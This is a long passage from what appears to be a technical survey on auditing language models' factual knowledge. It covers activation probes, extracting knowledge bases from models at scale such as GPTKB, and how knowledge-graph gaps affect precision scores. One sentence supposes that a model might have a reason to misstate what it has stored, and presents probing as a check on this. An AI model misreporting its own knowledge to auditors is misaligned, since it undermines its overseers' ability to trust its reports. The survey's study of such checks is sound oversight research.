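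Mendozza and Søgaard also found that pushing the activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, so the models do use this direction. This doesn't fully answer Levinstein and Herrmann, because if a probe had found plausibility instead of truth, pushing activations toward "plausible" would probably change the answers too.

### How stable is the boundary?

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 16 open models with sentences about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some sentences were true, some were false, some came from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and some were about invented things ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They trained a probe to separate true sentences from all the others. Then they relabeled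 the sentences about invented things as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many true sentences it no longer classified as true.

It dropped up to 32.7% of them. Sentences from fiction had a much smaller effect, apparently because models represent them more distinctly. Dies and colleagues call the lost sentences retracted beliefs. This term is misleading for the probes, because only the classifier changed, while the model's weights and activations stayed the same. The experiment shows that true sentences and sentences about unfamiliar things lie close together in these models, so a small change in the training labels can move the classifier's boundary a long way. This is a serious weakness for an audit, which will often cover obscure entities.

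In a second version of the test, they left out the probe and put 100 invented sentences before a question asking the model whether a true sentence was correct. The model no longer accepted up to 36.3% of the true sentences it had accepted before, so asking directly wasn't more stable than probing. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for reading beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile and need a basis in behavior. The prompting results suggest that behavioral evidence also needs to be tested for stability.

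### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

The strongest reason to read activations would be that they contain facts which no answer reveals. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Inside-Out*. For each question they took a set of correct and incorrect answers and defined knowledge as a share of pairs:

Knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

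The scores can come from the probabilities of the model's output tokens, which measures its external knowledge, or from a probe on its activations, which measures its internal knowledge. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds external knowledge.

Suppose the question is where Alan Turing died, and the candidates are Wilmslow (the correct answer), Warrington, London and Cambridge. Pairing Wilmslow with each of the others gives three pairs. If the output probabilities rank only Warrington above Wilmslow, external knowledge is 2/3. If the probe ranks Wilmslow first, internal knowledge is 1.

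Across three open models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by an average of 40%. In some cases the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

This large gap doesn't mean the models believed the hidden answers. The measure ranks answers in pairs, so a correct answer can win every pair by a narrow margin. Under the working definition, a model that never states an answer has no belief in it, so "stored information" is a better description. The probe also receives the candidate answer, so its task is recognition, which is easier than producing a name.

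A better prompt can often bring out such facts. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped the models they tested recall many stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, and Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gekhman and others with a similar finding. A model that fails a thousand times with one prompt may succeed within a few attempts with another. Before calling a fact hidden, an auditor should let the model reason, change the format, and ask about the candidate answer by name. Some facts will probably still be detectable only with a probe, but how many depends on how hard the auditor tries to elicit them.

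### Does the probe need this model?

If a probe detects information private to a model, it should work better on that model's activations than on another's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model given the same question.

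On the full sets of factual questions, a model's own activations had no clear advantage for two of the three models. This is probably because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of these questions, so signs that a question is hard for Gemma also predict failure for Llama. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which the two models differed. On those questions, the model's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but had no advantage in mathematics.

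These results are compatible with *Inside-Out*, because these probes saw only the question and predicted success, while the probes in *Inside-Out* judged particular answers. But the results show that a high score alone is little evidence of anything specific to a model. A model's own activations should matter most for false beliefs that only it holds, yet the probes were also much less accurate overall on the questions where models differed.

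### Controls for an audit

Before relying on a truth probe, an auditor should run at least these checks:

| Control | What the auditor does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | gives each object a random label, keeps it wherever the object recurs, and trains the probe again | a high score on new sentences, because the probe can succeed by memorizing objects |
| Held-out relations | trains on some relations and tests on others | a sharp drop, because the probe learned something particular to the training relations |
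| Another model's activations | trains the same probe on a second model and compares the two where the models' answers differ | an equal score, because the probe doesn't depend on what this model has stored |

A truth probe should work on relations it was not trained on. In linear relation decoding, held-out relations instead test whether a formula is specific to its own relation. For example, a formula for citizenship should fail to predict the country of birth of anyone who is a citizen of a different country.

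Linear relation decoding can also be tested by intervention. Hernandez and colleagues ran their formula backward to calculate how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for the model to output "guitar", as it does for Cat Stevens, instead of "trumpet". If the model outputs "guitar" after this change, the formula has captured something the model uses. With suitable settings, such edits generally worked more often for relations with higher faithfulness (a correlation of 0.84).

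### What access to weights adds

These methods require the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the tests. An auditor with the weights can check whether the model stores the correct fact even when it answers falsely, score a candidate triple in one pass instead of sampling many answers, and change a representation to see whether it affects the output. This could matter most if a model has a reason to misstate what it has stored, which is a problem more for oversight than for ordinary fact-checking.

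An audit with access to a model's weights still needs a knowledge graph and questions. A probe can't list the model's beliefs by itself, because someone has to supply labeled facts to train it and sentences for it to judge. Labels will also be scarcer for obscure entities, where errors are likely to be concentrated.

For most audits, it makes sense to question the model first and probe its activations only for disputed answers. If the model keeps answering "Entebbe" but a well-tested probe favors "Kampala", the auditor should record a false belief and a stored fact that conflicts with it, then look for a prompt that gets the model to answer "Kampala".

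## Having a model write out its own knowledge base

The tests and probes described so far all suffer from availability bias, because someone has to choose what to ask. The term comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

The alternative is to let the model's own answers determine the next question. This is called knowledge materialization, and in outline it is a simple algorithm:

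1. Put one entity, the seed, in a queue.
2. Take the entity at the front of the queue and ask the model for everything it knows about it, as triples.
3. Pick out the objects that are named entities, such as people, places and organizations, and ignore dates, numbers and phrases.
4. Add each of these to the end of the queue, unless it has been there before.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty or the money runs out.

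The program adds new entities to the end of the queue, so it finishes everything one step from the seed before it starts on anything two steps away. Computer scientists call this order breadth-first. One run that started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

### From dozens of facts to a hundred million

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, tried this with GPT-3. Their method, LMCRAWL, splits step 2 into two parts. It first prompts GPT-3 for the relations that apply to the entity, such as "educated at", and then for the objects of each relation separately. To discourage guessing, the prompt includes questions that GPT-3 had got wrong, answered with "Don't know". LMCRAWL also rephrases the names of entities and relations, and keeps an object only if at least two wordings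 of the relation produce it.

With these precautions, 83% of LMCRAWL's triples one step from the seed were true on 100 test seeds, compared with 55% for a plain version without "Don't know" and rephrasing. The graph for Alan Turing looked sensible except for a claim that computer science is named after him. But Cohen and colleagues went only two steps from each seed, partly because of the cost and partly because errors spread when a model is prompted for facts about an entity it made up.

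Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, made the process efficient enough to run on millions of entities. Their method, GPTKB, replaces LMCRAWL's many questions about each entity with a single prompt for all its facts. It also has the model pick out the named entities, because earlier attempts had drifted into translations and other linguistic material.

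The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Without such hints, the models returned similar numbers of facts for famous and obscure subjects. With them, the answers clustered around the suggested numbers. In the finished collection, 860,000 entities have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most of the others are close to one of these figures. The length of an entry is therefore a poor measure of how much the model knows about its subject.

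The same group has since made two more large collections. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) applied a revised version to GPT-5.1.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB 1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
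| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |

All of these runs stopped while the model could still produce more facts. The first two stopped ten steps from the seed. Version 2.0 made about one million requests for facts, so roughly 600,000 of its 1.6 million entities appear only as objects in triples about other entities.

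The sizes of the collections therefore reflect decisions about when to stop. In 2024, Hu and colleagues estimated that a run on GPT-4o, which is larger than GPT-4o-mini, would cost about $825,000, assuming that a model's knowledge grows in proportion to its size. If that assumption is roughly right, 100 million triples may be a much smaller share of GPT-4.1's knowledge than of GPT-4o-mini's.

### Telling entities apart

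A model outputs names without identifiers, and the first two versions of GPTKB mostly treated each name as one entity. This splits some things into several entries. The first version has separate entries for "Elbe", "Elbe River", "River Elbe" and other variants, which give different lengths for the river, 1,094 and 1,091 kilometers. Treating each name as one entity also merges things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's 2005 film, because a prompt that contains only the name could refer to either.

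Version 2.0 gives each entity an identifier, a label, a one-sentence description and a list of other names. Suppose the collection already contains Munich the city, and GPT-5.1 produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich). The program then proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, reads the whole triple and decides whether the object is a named entity. The context is necessary because "01099", for example, is a postcode in one triple and a band in another.
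2. In the first round of disambiguation, the program finds the five existing entities with the most similar labels and shows them to GPT-5-mini, together with their descriptions and the triple. The model can choose one of them, "none of the above" or "unsure". An actor's notable work is not the capital of Bavaria, so it should choose "none of the above".
3. GPT-5.1 uses the triple to write a description of the new entity, in this case a historical drama film from 2005.
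4. In the second round, the program considers only entities labeled exactly "Munich" and selects the five whose descriptions are most similar to the new one. If GPT-5-mini recognizes the film among them, the program links the triple to it. Otherwise the film gets its own identifier.

When the program later asks GPT-5.1 for facts about the film, it includes the description in the prompt.

The second round is for names that many entities share. The collection has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", each for a different university, so a list of five candidates chosen by label will often leave out the right one. When Hu and colleagues removed this round, the program wrongly merged 5 of 100 new entities into existing ones. In 22 of 100 other cases, it linked a name to an entity that still had a duplicate in the collection.

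Avoiding duplicate entities also slows the program. If it processes "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same moment, neither is in the collection yet, so it adds both as new entities. To prevent this, it processes similar names one at a time until a name has come up more than 50 times. This probably accounts for part of the 70 days.

To measure the accuracy of the result, people checked 100 cases of each kind.

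| What the program did | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged two mentions with the same name | 98% |
| Merged two mentions with different names | 91% |
| Kept two entities with the same name apart | 100% |
| Kept entities with different names apart | 95% |

One of the wrong merges combined two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga, who lived about a century apart. The last figure may be slightly too high, because the checkers looked for duplicates only among the 20 most similar names, so they would have missed a duplicate with a very different name.

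Disambiguating names can greatly change an audit's results. If every name counts as a separate entity, GPT-5.1's triples give the eurozone 365 members. Disambiguation reduces this to 30, while the actual number is 21. An auditor who counted names would record more than 340 false beliefs about the eurozone, although most of these are presumably other names for the real members. Hu and colleagues attribute the nine remaining extra members to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments, so these may not be mistakes about who uses the euro either.

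Disambiguation also brings a second model into the audit. If GPT-5-mini confuses two people, the collection will contain a false statement that GPT-5.1 never made. Users can trace such cases on the GPTKB website. In their description of the site, Hu and colleagues show how to open the decision that linked "The Big Apple" to New York City and see which candidates the model chose from. An auditor should check the record of such a decision before attributing a strange triple to GPT-5.1.

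### A tool for smaller collections

Few auditors can spend 70 days on one model. GPTKB Studio, which Giordano and colleagues presented in November 2026, is a free web tool that builds a collection on a single topic. The user chooses a model, a topic, a seed and a language, and can limit the number of entities, the distance from the seed, the running time and the cost. The tool shows the queue grow and shrink, and the user can download the collection afterwards as a database.

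The largest run so far used Google's Gemma 4 26B on the topic of Germany, starting from Berlin. It ended by itself after 6.3 days, having produced 223,237 triples about 29,423 entities.

Studio uses the disambiguation method of version 2.0, but was less accurate in its own test, which used smaller open models to decide on merges. One of the researchers checked 61 merges, and 78% were correct after weighting to represent all merges. A typical error merged the German word for "sun god" into Shamash, a specific sun god. Users can require names to be more similar before the tool considers merging them. In a test on ancient Babylon, this raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but the collection grew from 662 entities to 1,104, largely through duplicates. The better setting depends on the audit, because wrong merges create false statements, while duplicates hide contradictions by leaving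 the conflicting statements in separate entries.

### Whether the process ends

A model with a finite store of facts should eventually run out of new entities unless it makes things up. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested this on three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They instructed the model to return nothing if a subject was off topic.

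All ten runs on each topic with GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, ended within about three hours. The runs on Babylon found an average of 1,670 entities and went about 20 steps from the seed. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, also finished on Babylon. Three others, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B, were still running when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours. By then Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples and DeepSeek-R1 1.2 million, compared with about 12,000 from GPT-4.1-mini. Teuken 7B repeatedly broke the required output format.

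Giordano and Razniewski found several patterns in the output of these models:

- Llama 4 Scout gave made-up Wikidata identifiers, such as Q768509, as the names of entities.
- It also left the topic, for example for Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947.
- DeepSeek-R1 classified phrases such as "section of Babylon" as named entities, which sent them back into the queue.
- Teuken got stuck on the name of a king, "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and each extra syllable counted as a new entity.

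Language also made a difference. GPT-4.1-mini finished in seven of ten languages but not in Italian, German or French, where it kept producing longer versions of names it had already given, such as "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" after "Government of Elam". The researchers found no clear link between whether the model finished and how common the language is on the web.

A model that fails to finish in one setup may finish in another, and vice versa. When Giordano and colleagues repeated the Babylon test without disambiguation, Llama 3.3 70B finished in Italian and German in well under an hour. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in about an hour in the earlier study, was still running at the six-hour limit, with more than seven times as many entities as before. The repeat used a different model to identify named entities, which may partly explain the change. An auditor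 therefore can't treat finishing as a fixed trait of the model, because it depends on the whole procedure.

Nobody has shown that a run without a topic would ever end. It would keep going if the model kept inventing names on even one subject.

### What changes in a second run

Giordano and Razniewski also compared repeated runs with identical settings. They measured the overlap between the sets of entity names A and B from two runs with the Jaccard similarity:

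J(A, B) = names in both runs ÷ names in at least one run

If one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, they share one of four distinct names, so J is 0.25. The average J was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for *The Big Bang Theory* and 0.51 for the DAX.

A value of 0.33 means that one third of the distinct names across the two runs appear in both, which is half of each run's names if the runs are the same size. The researchers also counted near-identical names as matches, using a program that compares meanings. For Babylon, 58% of each run's names then had a match in the other run, only about eight percentage points more than exact matching would give.

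They conclude that the extracted knowledge is consistent but variably expressed. The numbers suggest that this is too generous. If wording were the main difference, the looser comparison should have closed most of the gap, although its threshold was strict and will have missed some paraphrases. The researchers' own sample points the same way. They took 20 entities that were in one run and missing from the next, and looked for the reason:

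| Why the entity was missing | Entities |
|---|---|
| The entity that would have led to it was also missing | 10 |
| It was there under a slightly different name | 5 |
| The model left out the relation that would have led to it | 3 |
| The model didn't classify it as a named entity this time | 2 |

In half of the cases, then, the second run never queried the model about the entity, so the entity's absence doesn't show whether the model had facts about it.

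Individual entries also vary in length. Hammurabi, the seed of every Babylon run, had 14 triples in one run and 40 in another, and the 40 included all 14. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, the answers fell mainly into two groups, one averaging 21 triples and the other 38. Whether the list was short or long seems to have determined which facts appeared.

Results are more stable for well-known entities. In the Babylon runs, the Jaccard similarity was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most statements in Wikidata and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata. But an auditor most needs this method for obscure entities, because a graph supplies no questions about them.

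### Comparing two models

An auditor may want to compare the beliefs of two models or two versions of the same model. The differences between them have to be larger than those between repeated runs of one model. The next table gives the results for Babylon when the researchers changed one setting at a time. "Variation in size" is the standard deviation of the number of entities divided by its mean.

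| What changed between runs | Jaccard similarity | Entities with a close match | Variation in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58% | 0.12 |
| Seed entity | 0.33 | 58% | 0.10 |
| More randomness in the output | 0.32 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Model (only those that finished) | 0.27 | 50% | 0.43 |
| Language (names translated into English) | 0.06 | 28% | 0.90 |

The choice of seed has little effect on the result. Runs from ten different seeds, ranging from a famous king to a minor goddess, led to much the same result as ten runs from Hammurabi. Changing the language has a large effect, though some of the mismatch comes from automatic translation of the names.

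The row for models matters most for an audit. Two runs of different models had a similarity of 0.27, not much below the 0.33 for two runs of the same model. If an auditor runs each model once and lists the differences, most of them could be ordinary variation between runs.

Differences in answer length are also misleading. Giordano and colleagues gave eight models the same prompt about Babylon, and the average answer ranged from 10 triples per entity for Llama 3.3 70B to 106 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This range reflects how the models tend to answer more than what they know about Babylon.

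GPTKB 1.5 and 2.0 are also hard to compare because more than the model changed. The newer prompt suggests 25 to 50 facts for popular subjects instead of 50 to 100, the program merges names differently, and the run stopped much earlier. So if a triple is in the GPT-4.1 collection but not in the GPT-5.1 collection, that doesn't show that the newer model has lost or corrected the belief.

A fairer design gives both models the same entities and the same prompt, repeats each request several times and uses the same model for disambiguation. The website for version 1.5 has a simple form of this comparison, showing five models' outputs for 100 entities side by side. For the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the GPT model produces 40 triples and the Llama model 14, but both give a birth date that conflicts with Wikipedia. A shared error like this is informative regardless of how long the lists are. If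 only one model's output includes a fact, the auditor should query the other model about it directly.

An auditor can also combine repeated runs. Giordano and Razniewski kept only the entities that appeared in all of three runs and compared them with the same selection from three other runs. The share with a close match rose from 58% to 75%. For the final version of their Babylon collection, they kept triples that occurred in at least three of ten runs, which left 12,738 of 53,320. Only 1,160 occurred in all ten. This filter suits an auditor who wants to find the statements a model produces reliably, but it will remove many statements about obscure entities. Combining runs matters less for averages, since overall scores in their benchmark of 20 models varied little from run to run.

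### Epistemic twins as an audit record

The GPTKB team wants such collections to become a normal part of releasing a model. The position paper *Epistemic Twins* calls them epistemic twins and defines them as large, human-readable approximations of a model. Giordano and colleagues summarize its proposal as a standard audit document that would eventually accompany each model, much like the model cards in which developers describe a model's uses and test results.

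The main attraction of a twin is that anyone could search it without access to the model and without deciding in advance what to look for. Since the facts are in a database, one query can replace thousands of prompts. Hu and colleagues counted how often each year appeared as a value in the first collection and found 549 triples for 2023 but only 75 for 2024, which matches the training cutoff given in the model's own output. Having the facts in a database also let Ghosh and colleagues check symmetric relations across a whole collection. A twin would also remain searchable after a company withdraws the model.

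*LLMPEDIA* (2026) has models from three families write encyclopedia articles instead of triples, then breaks the articles into single claims for checking.

The term "twin" overstates what the method delivers, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons. One is that the method, like any open request, gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. This bound can be loose. In the runs on Hammurabi, one answer could contain barely a third of the facts in another. If a twin doesn't mention a dangerous or embarrassing belief, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

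The prompts also affect what an auditor finds. Materialization avoids the biases of a test designer, but it favors what the model mentions readily and what the prompts allow. The prompt that picks out entities in version 2.0 accepts only English names in Latin script. One query on this collection returned 86,000 results for the United States and 1,000 for China. The imbalance may come from GPT-5.1's training data, but English prompts and a filter for English names would also favor the United States. An auditor could repeat part of the run in Chinese to separate the two effects.

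A twin also gives no reason to trust its statements. Hu and colleagues note that version 2.0 attaches no references to its triples. The website can show the path from Vannevar Bush to a given fact and each naming decision along the way, but it can't show a source that supports the fact or the text from which the model learned it. The collection is fixed in time, and updating it means running the whole process again on a newer model.

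A twin also differs from a list of beliefs because the working definition requires stable answers, and each of the large runs asked about an entity only once, with one prompt. Some triples will be guesses that the model would not repeat. An auditor should therefore treat a twin as a very long list of candidates, pick out the statements that matter for the audit, and retest each one in other wordings and formats. This takes a few dozen calls per statement, which is practical for thousands of triples but not for 38 million.

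## What it means when a statement is missing from the graph

An auditor who looks up a model's statements in a knowledge graph will often find neither a matching triple nor a conflicting one. This happened with GPT-4.1's true statement that Turing worked in mathematical biology. The rule for counting such statements can affect the score more than the model's accuracy does. If a model states 1,000 triples and 900 are true, its measured precision against the same graph can be 40% or 78%, depending on the rule.

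### Closed and open worlds

Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) distinguished two rules for answering questions from a database. A statement that doesn't follow from the database is treated as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption.

The closed-world assumption suits a flight timetable because the airline lists every flight it operates. If the timetable has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a traveler can conclude that the flight doesn't connect those cities.

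Another of Reiter's examples is a table of four teachers and three students that records four of the twelve possible pairs. Two of the teachers have no entry with student B. Under the closed-world assumption, those two don't teach B. We can't conclude that under the open-world assumption unless the table also includes the eight negative facts. Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so database designers leave them out. This works only if the table includes every true pair. If the school isn't sure whether a teacher has a certain student, leaving out the pair amounts to recording a "no".

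Encyclopedias and general knowledge graphs have gaps everywhere, so the open-world assumption fits them better. But on its own, it never allows the answer "no". *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens. Under the open-world assumption, the search returns nobody, because any winner might have a US citizenship that the graph doesn't record.

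An auditor who uses a judge model has to tell it which rule to apply to missing information and check that it does so. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) tested models on 960 items that presented the same scenarios under different rules. Some models answered "unknown" even though the prompt told them to treat missing information as false, and a model could make many such mistakes and still score well overall. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) describes a similar test that keeps the question and the facts fixed and varies only how much of the topic the source covers.

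### How much real graphs leave out

*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2016 Wikidata listed a father for only 2% of the people in it. DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, had 6 of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize, a computing award. The paper also cites a finding that 69% to 99% of entities in popular graphs lacked at least one property that other entities of the same class had. This range overstates the gaps, since some people have no spouse or awards to list.

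Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) report in *Knowledge Vault* that in October 2013 Freebase had no place of birth for 71% of its people and no nationality for 75%. These figures are old, so an auditor should measure the gaps again for the relations in the audit.

Razniewski and colleagues decline to name an incomplete entry in a real graph because, whenever they named one in earlier papers, readers filled the gap and made the example out of date. An auditor should therefore save a copy of the graph, since a statement that is missing today may be added by next month.

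### Rules in between

Dong and colleagues at Google had to label triples that programs had extracted from the web, 1.6 billion in all. They used Freebase as the reference but considered the closed-world assumption too dangerous, given its gaps. Their "local closed-world assumption" looks at one slot at a time, meaning one subject with one relation, such as Marie Curie's awards:

1. If the graph contains the triple, it counts as true.
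2. If the graph lacks the triple but lists another object in the slot, the triple counts as false.
3. If the slot is empty, the triple gets no label and drops out of the score.

A year earlier, *AMIE*, by Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, had introduced the same idea under the name "partial completeness assumption", which is the assumption that if the graph lists any object for a subject and relation, it lists them all. The table applies the rules to a small example entry from the survey by Razniewski and colleagues. The entry gives Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, lists the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal as her awards, and lists no children.

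| Model's statement | In reality | Closed world | Partial completeness | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| born in Warsaw | true | true | true | true |
| born in Paris | false | false | false | unknown |
| won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | true | false | false | unknown |
| had a child called Irène | true | false | no label | unknown |
| had a child called Albert | false | false | no label | unknown |

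Partial completeness is safe when each subject has one object, as with birth dates. It also tends to work when most subjects have only one. Galárraga and colleagues measure this with a relation's functionality:

Functionality = subjects that have the relation ÷ triples with the relation

If 100 people have 110 citizenships between them, the functionality of citizenship is 0.91. Functionality also depends on which way the relation is read. A film usually has one director, but a director may have made dozens of films, so *AMIE* applies the assumption to the film's list of directors.

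The assumption fails when editors enter only the best-known objects. Freebase often listed about five actors for a film, although most casts have 10 to 20. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, a 2015 paper on the same kind of web extraction, acknowledges this problem but defends the assumption, arguing that most relations have only one or two true values.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule by having people check a sample of triples from ten relations. They scored their programs by how often they gave a true triple a higher probability than a false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

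| Program | Labels from the rule | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses existing Freebase links | 0.943 | 0.843 |
| Reads web pages | 0.872 | 0.852 |
| Combines both | 0.959 | 0.869 |

They considered the drop for the combined program small enough to justify the rule. But the rule also gave the Freebase-based program a clear lead over the web reader, which disappeared when human labels were used. The rule probably rewarded the Freebase-based program for having learned which triples Freebase tends to contain. The same effect could distort an audit that compares language models.

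The evidence from *AMIE* is more favorable. The program predicts new triples from patterns such as "people usually live in the country they are citizens of". The researchers estimated each pattern's precision from an older graph, then checked its new predictions against a later version and Wikipedia. For the 20 most precise patterns, the closed-world estimate was off by 0.76 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the partial completeness estimate by 0.32. Over all patterns, the average errors were 0.33 and 0.29. Partial completeness was more accurate, but neither estimate was accurate enough to replace a measured precision.

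Galárraga and colleagues (2016) treat the closed-world and partial completeness assumptions as cases of one rule, under which a slot counts as complete if it has at least k objects. The closed-world assumption sets k to 0, and partial completeness sets it to 1. For parents, 2 is a sensible choice.

### Rejecting a statement without closing the world

A more cautious auditor counts a missing triple as false only if something specific rules it out, such as a different value in the graph for a relation that can have only one. This test assumes that different names refer to different individuals, which Reiter (1981) calls the unique name assumption in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*. The test also wrongly rejects a triple when its value differs from the graph's only in level of detail, so Dong and colleagues used geographical data to accept Hawaii as Obama's birthplace when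 Freebase had Honolulu.

A completeness statement declares that part of the graph has no gaps. If editors state that the list of winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics is complete, an auditor can reject the claim that a physicist not on the list won it, even if that physicist's own entry lists no awards. A related kind of statement gives only the number of facts that should be in the graph. If Curie received 37 awards and the graph has two, its recall for her awards is 2 ÷ 37, or about 5%.

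Completeness statements can go out of date, for example when someone wins another prize, and they make little sense for relations without clear limits, such as hobbies. Einstein's hobbies included the violin, but it's unclear whether going for walks should count. Where completeness statements exist, they can prevent serious mistakes. *Completeness-aware Rule Learning from Knowledge Graphs* (Pellissier Tanon, Stepanova and colleagues, 2018) uses them to avoid conclusions such as "all artists have won an award", which a program may draw from an incomplete graph.

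Editors can also enter a negative fact directly, as with Wikidata's "no value" for Turing's spouse. They can't enter every true negative statement, because there are practically infinitely many. Razniewski and colleagues suggest recording those that would surprise people, for example that Stephen Hawking never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. A model's false statements are often plausible, so these entries may be useful to an auditor even if there are few of them. Negative entries can also become false, for instance when a single person marries.

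### One thousand statements under each rule

Suppose that a model states 1,000 triples, which fall into these groups:

| Where the statement falls | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| in the graph | 400 | 0 |
| in a single-valued slot with a different object | 0 | 60 |
| in a many-valued slot that the graph fills only in part | 50 | 0 |
| in an empty slot | 450 | 40 |
| total | 900 | 100 |

The model's true precision is 90%. Under the closed-world assumption, its measured precision is 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40%. Under partial completeness, the auditor drops the 490 statements in empty slots and counts the 50 true ones in partly filled slots as false, which gives 400 ÷ (400 + 60 + 50) = 78%. If the auditor rejects only the 60 statements that conflict with a single-valued entry and drops the other missing statements, the result is 400 ÷ 460 = 87%.

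The 78% estimate is too low here, but it could just as easily be too high. If 450 of the statements in empty slots were false and only 40 true, the model's true precision would be 49%, but the estimate under the partial completeness assumption would still be 78%.

Under the open-world assumption, an auditor can only give a range. Let n be the number of statements, s the number that the graph supports and c the number that it contradicts. The other u = n − s − c statements are undecided. If t of them are true, then:

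Precision = (s + t) ÷ n

The number t lies between 0 and u, so:

s ÷ n ≤ precision ≤ (s + u) ÷ n = 1 − c ÷ n

In the example, u is 540 and the range runs from 40% to 94%. The lower end always equals the closed-world score. Without the rule for single-valued relations, the upper end would be 100%.

These bounds assume that the graph is right and that the auditor has matched every statement correctly. If 20 of the 400 supporting entries were wrong, the lower bound would fall to 38%.

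Now suppose that a complete list of prizewinners refutes 10 of the 40 false statements in empty slots, and "no value" entries refute another 10. The number of contradicted statements rises to 80 and the upper bound falls to 92%. Adding these 20 verdicts to the partial completeness score lowers it from 78% to 75%, further from the true value, even though all 20 are correct. The score covers only the statements that the auditor could label, and new labels can make those statements less representative of the full set.

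Narrowing the range substantially requires checking statements against sources outside the graph. Of the 540 undecided statements, 500 are true, so someone who checked a random sample of 100 would find about 93 true ones. The estimated precision would then be (400 + 0.93 × 540) ÷ 1,000 = 90%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Judge models could do some of this checking. *BLADE* (2026) describes a panel of three judge models that label triples true, false or uncertain. The strictest rule keeps a label only if all three judges agree on true or false, each with a confidence of at least 0.8, and each cites the evidence it was given. No fourth model breaks ties, because forcing a decision would hide the uncertainty. The judges' agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simply discarding the statements on which such a panel disagrees would probably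 make the estimate of precision too high, since these statements are probably false more often than the rest.

### Estimating where a graph is complete

An auditor could also apply the closed-world assumption only where the graph is probably complete. One way to estimate how many entities it lacks comes from biology. If a biologist marks seven fish in a pond and later finds marks on 40% of a new catch, the pond holds about 7 ÷ 0.4, or 17 fish. For Wikidata, each edit can count as catching an entity:

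Estimated total = entities in the graph ÷ (1 − f₁ ÷ n)

Here n is the number of entities that editors touched in some period, and f₁ is the number they touched exactly once. If the graph has 1,000 lighthouses and editors touched 200 of them, including 40 only once, the estimate is 1,250. Razniewski and colleagues report that estimates of this type approached the true total for five of eight classes. The method assumes that editors pick entities at random. In practice they may never get to obscure ones, so the estimate could be too low where an auditor most needs it.

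For single slots, Galárraga and colleagues trained a program on examples that people had labeled complete or incomplete. Its clues include how many objects the slot has, whether they changed between versions of the graph, and how many facts the graph holds about the subject. According to the survey, combining the clues gave F1 scores of 90% to 100% on all ten relations except "spouse".

Text can also help. The sentence "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school" suggests that she had no other children, since a writer would normally have mentioned them. Programs that use such clues are less reliable, with F1 scores of 45% to 75%.

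### How missing facts distort ranking scores

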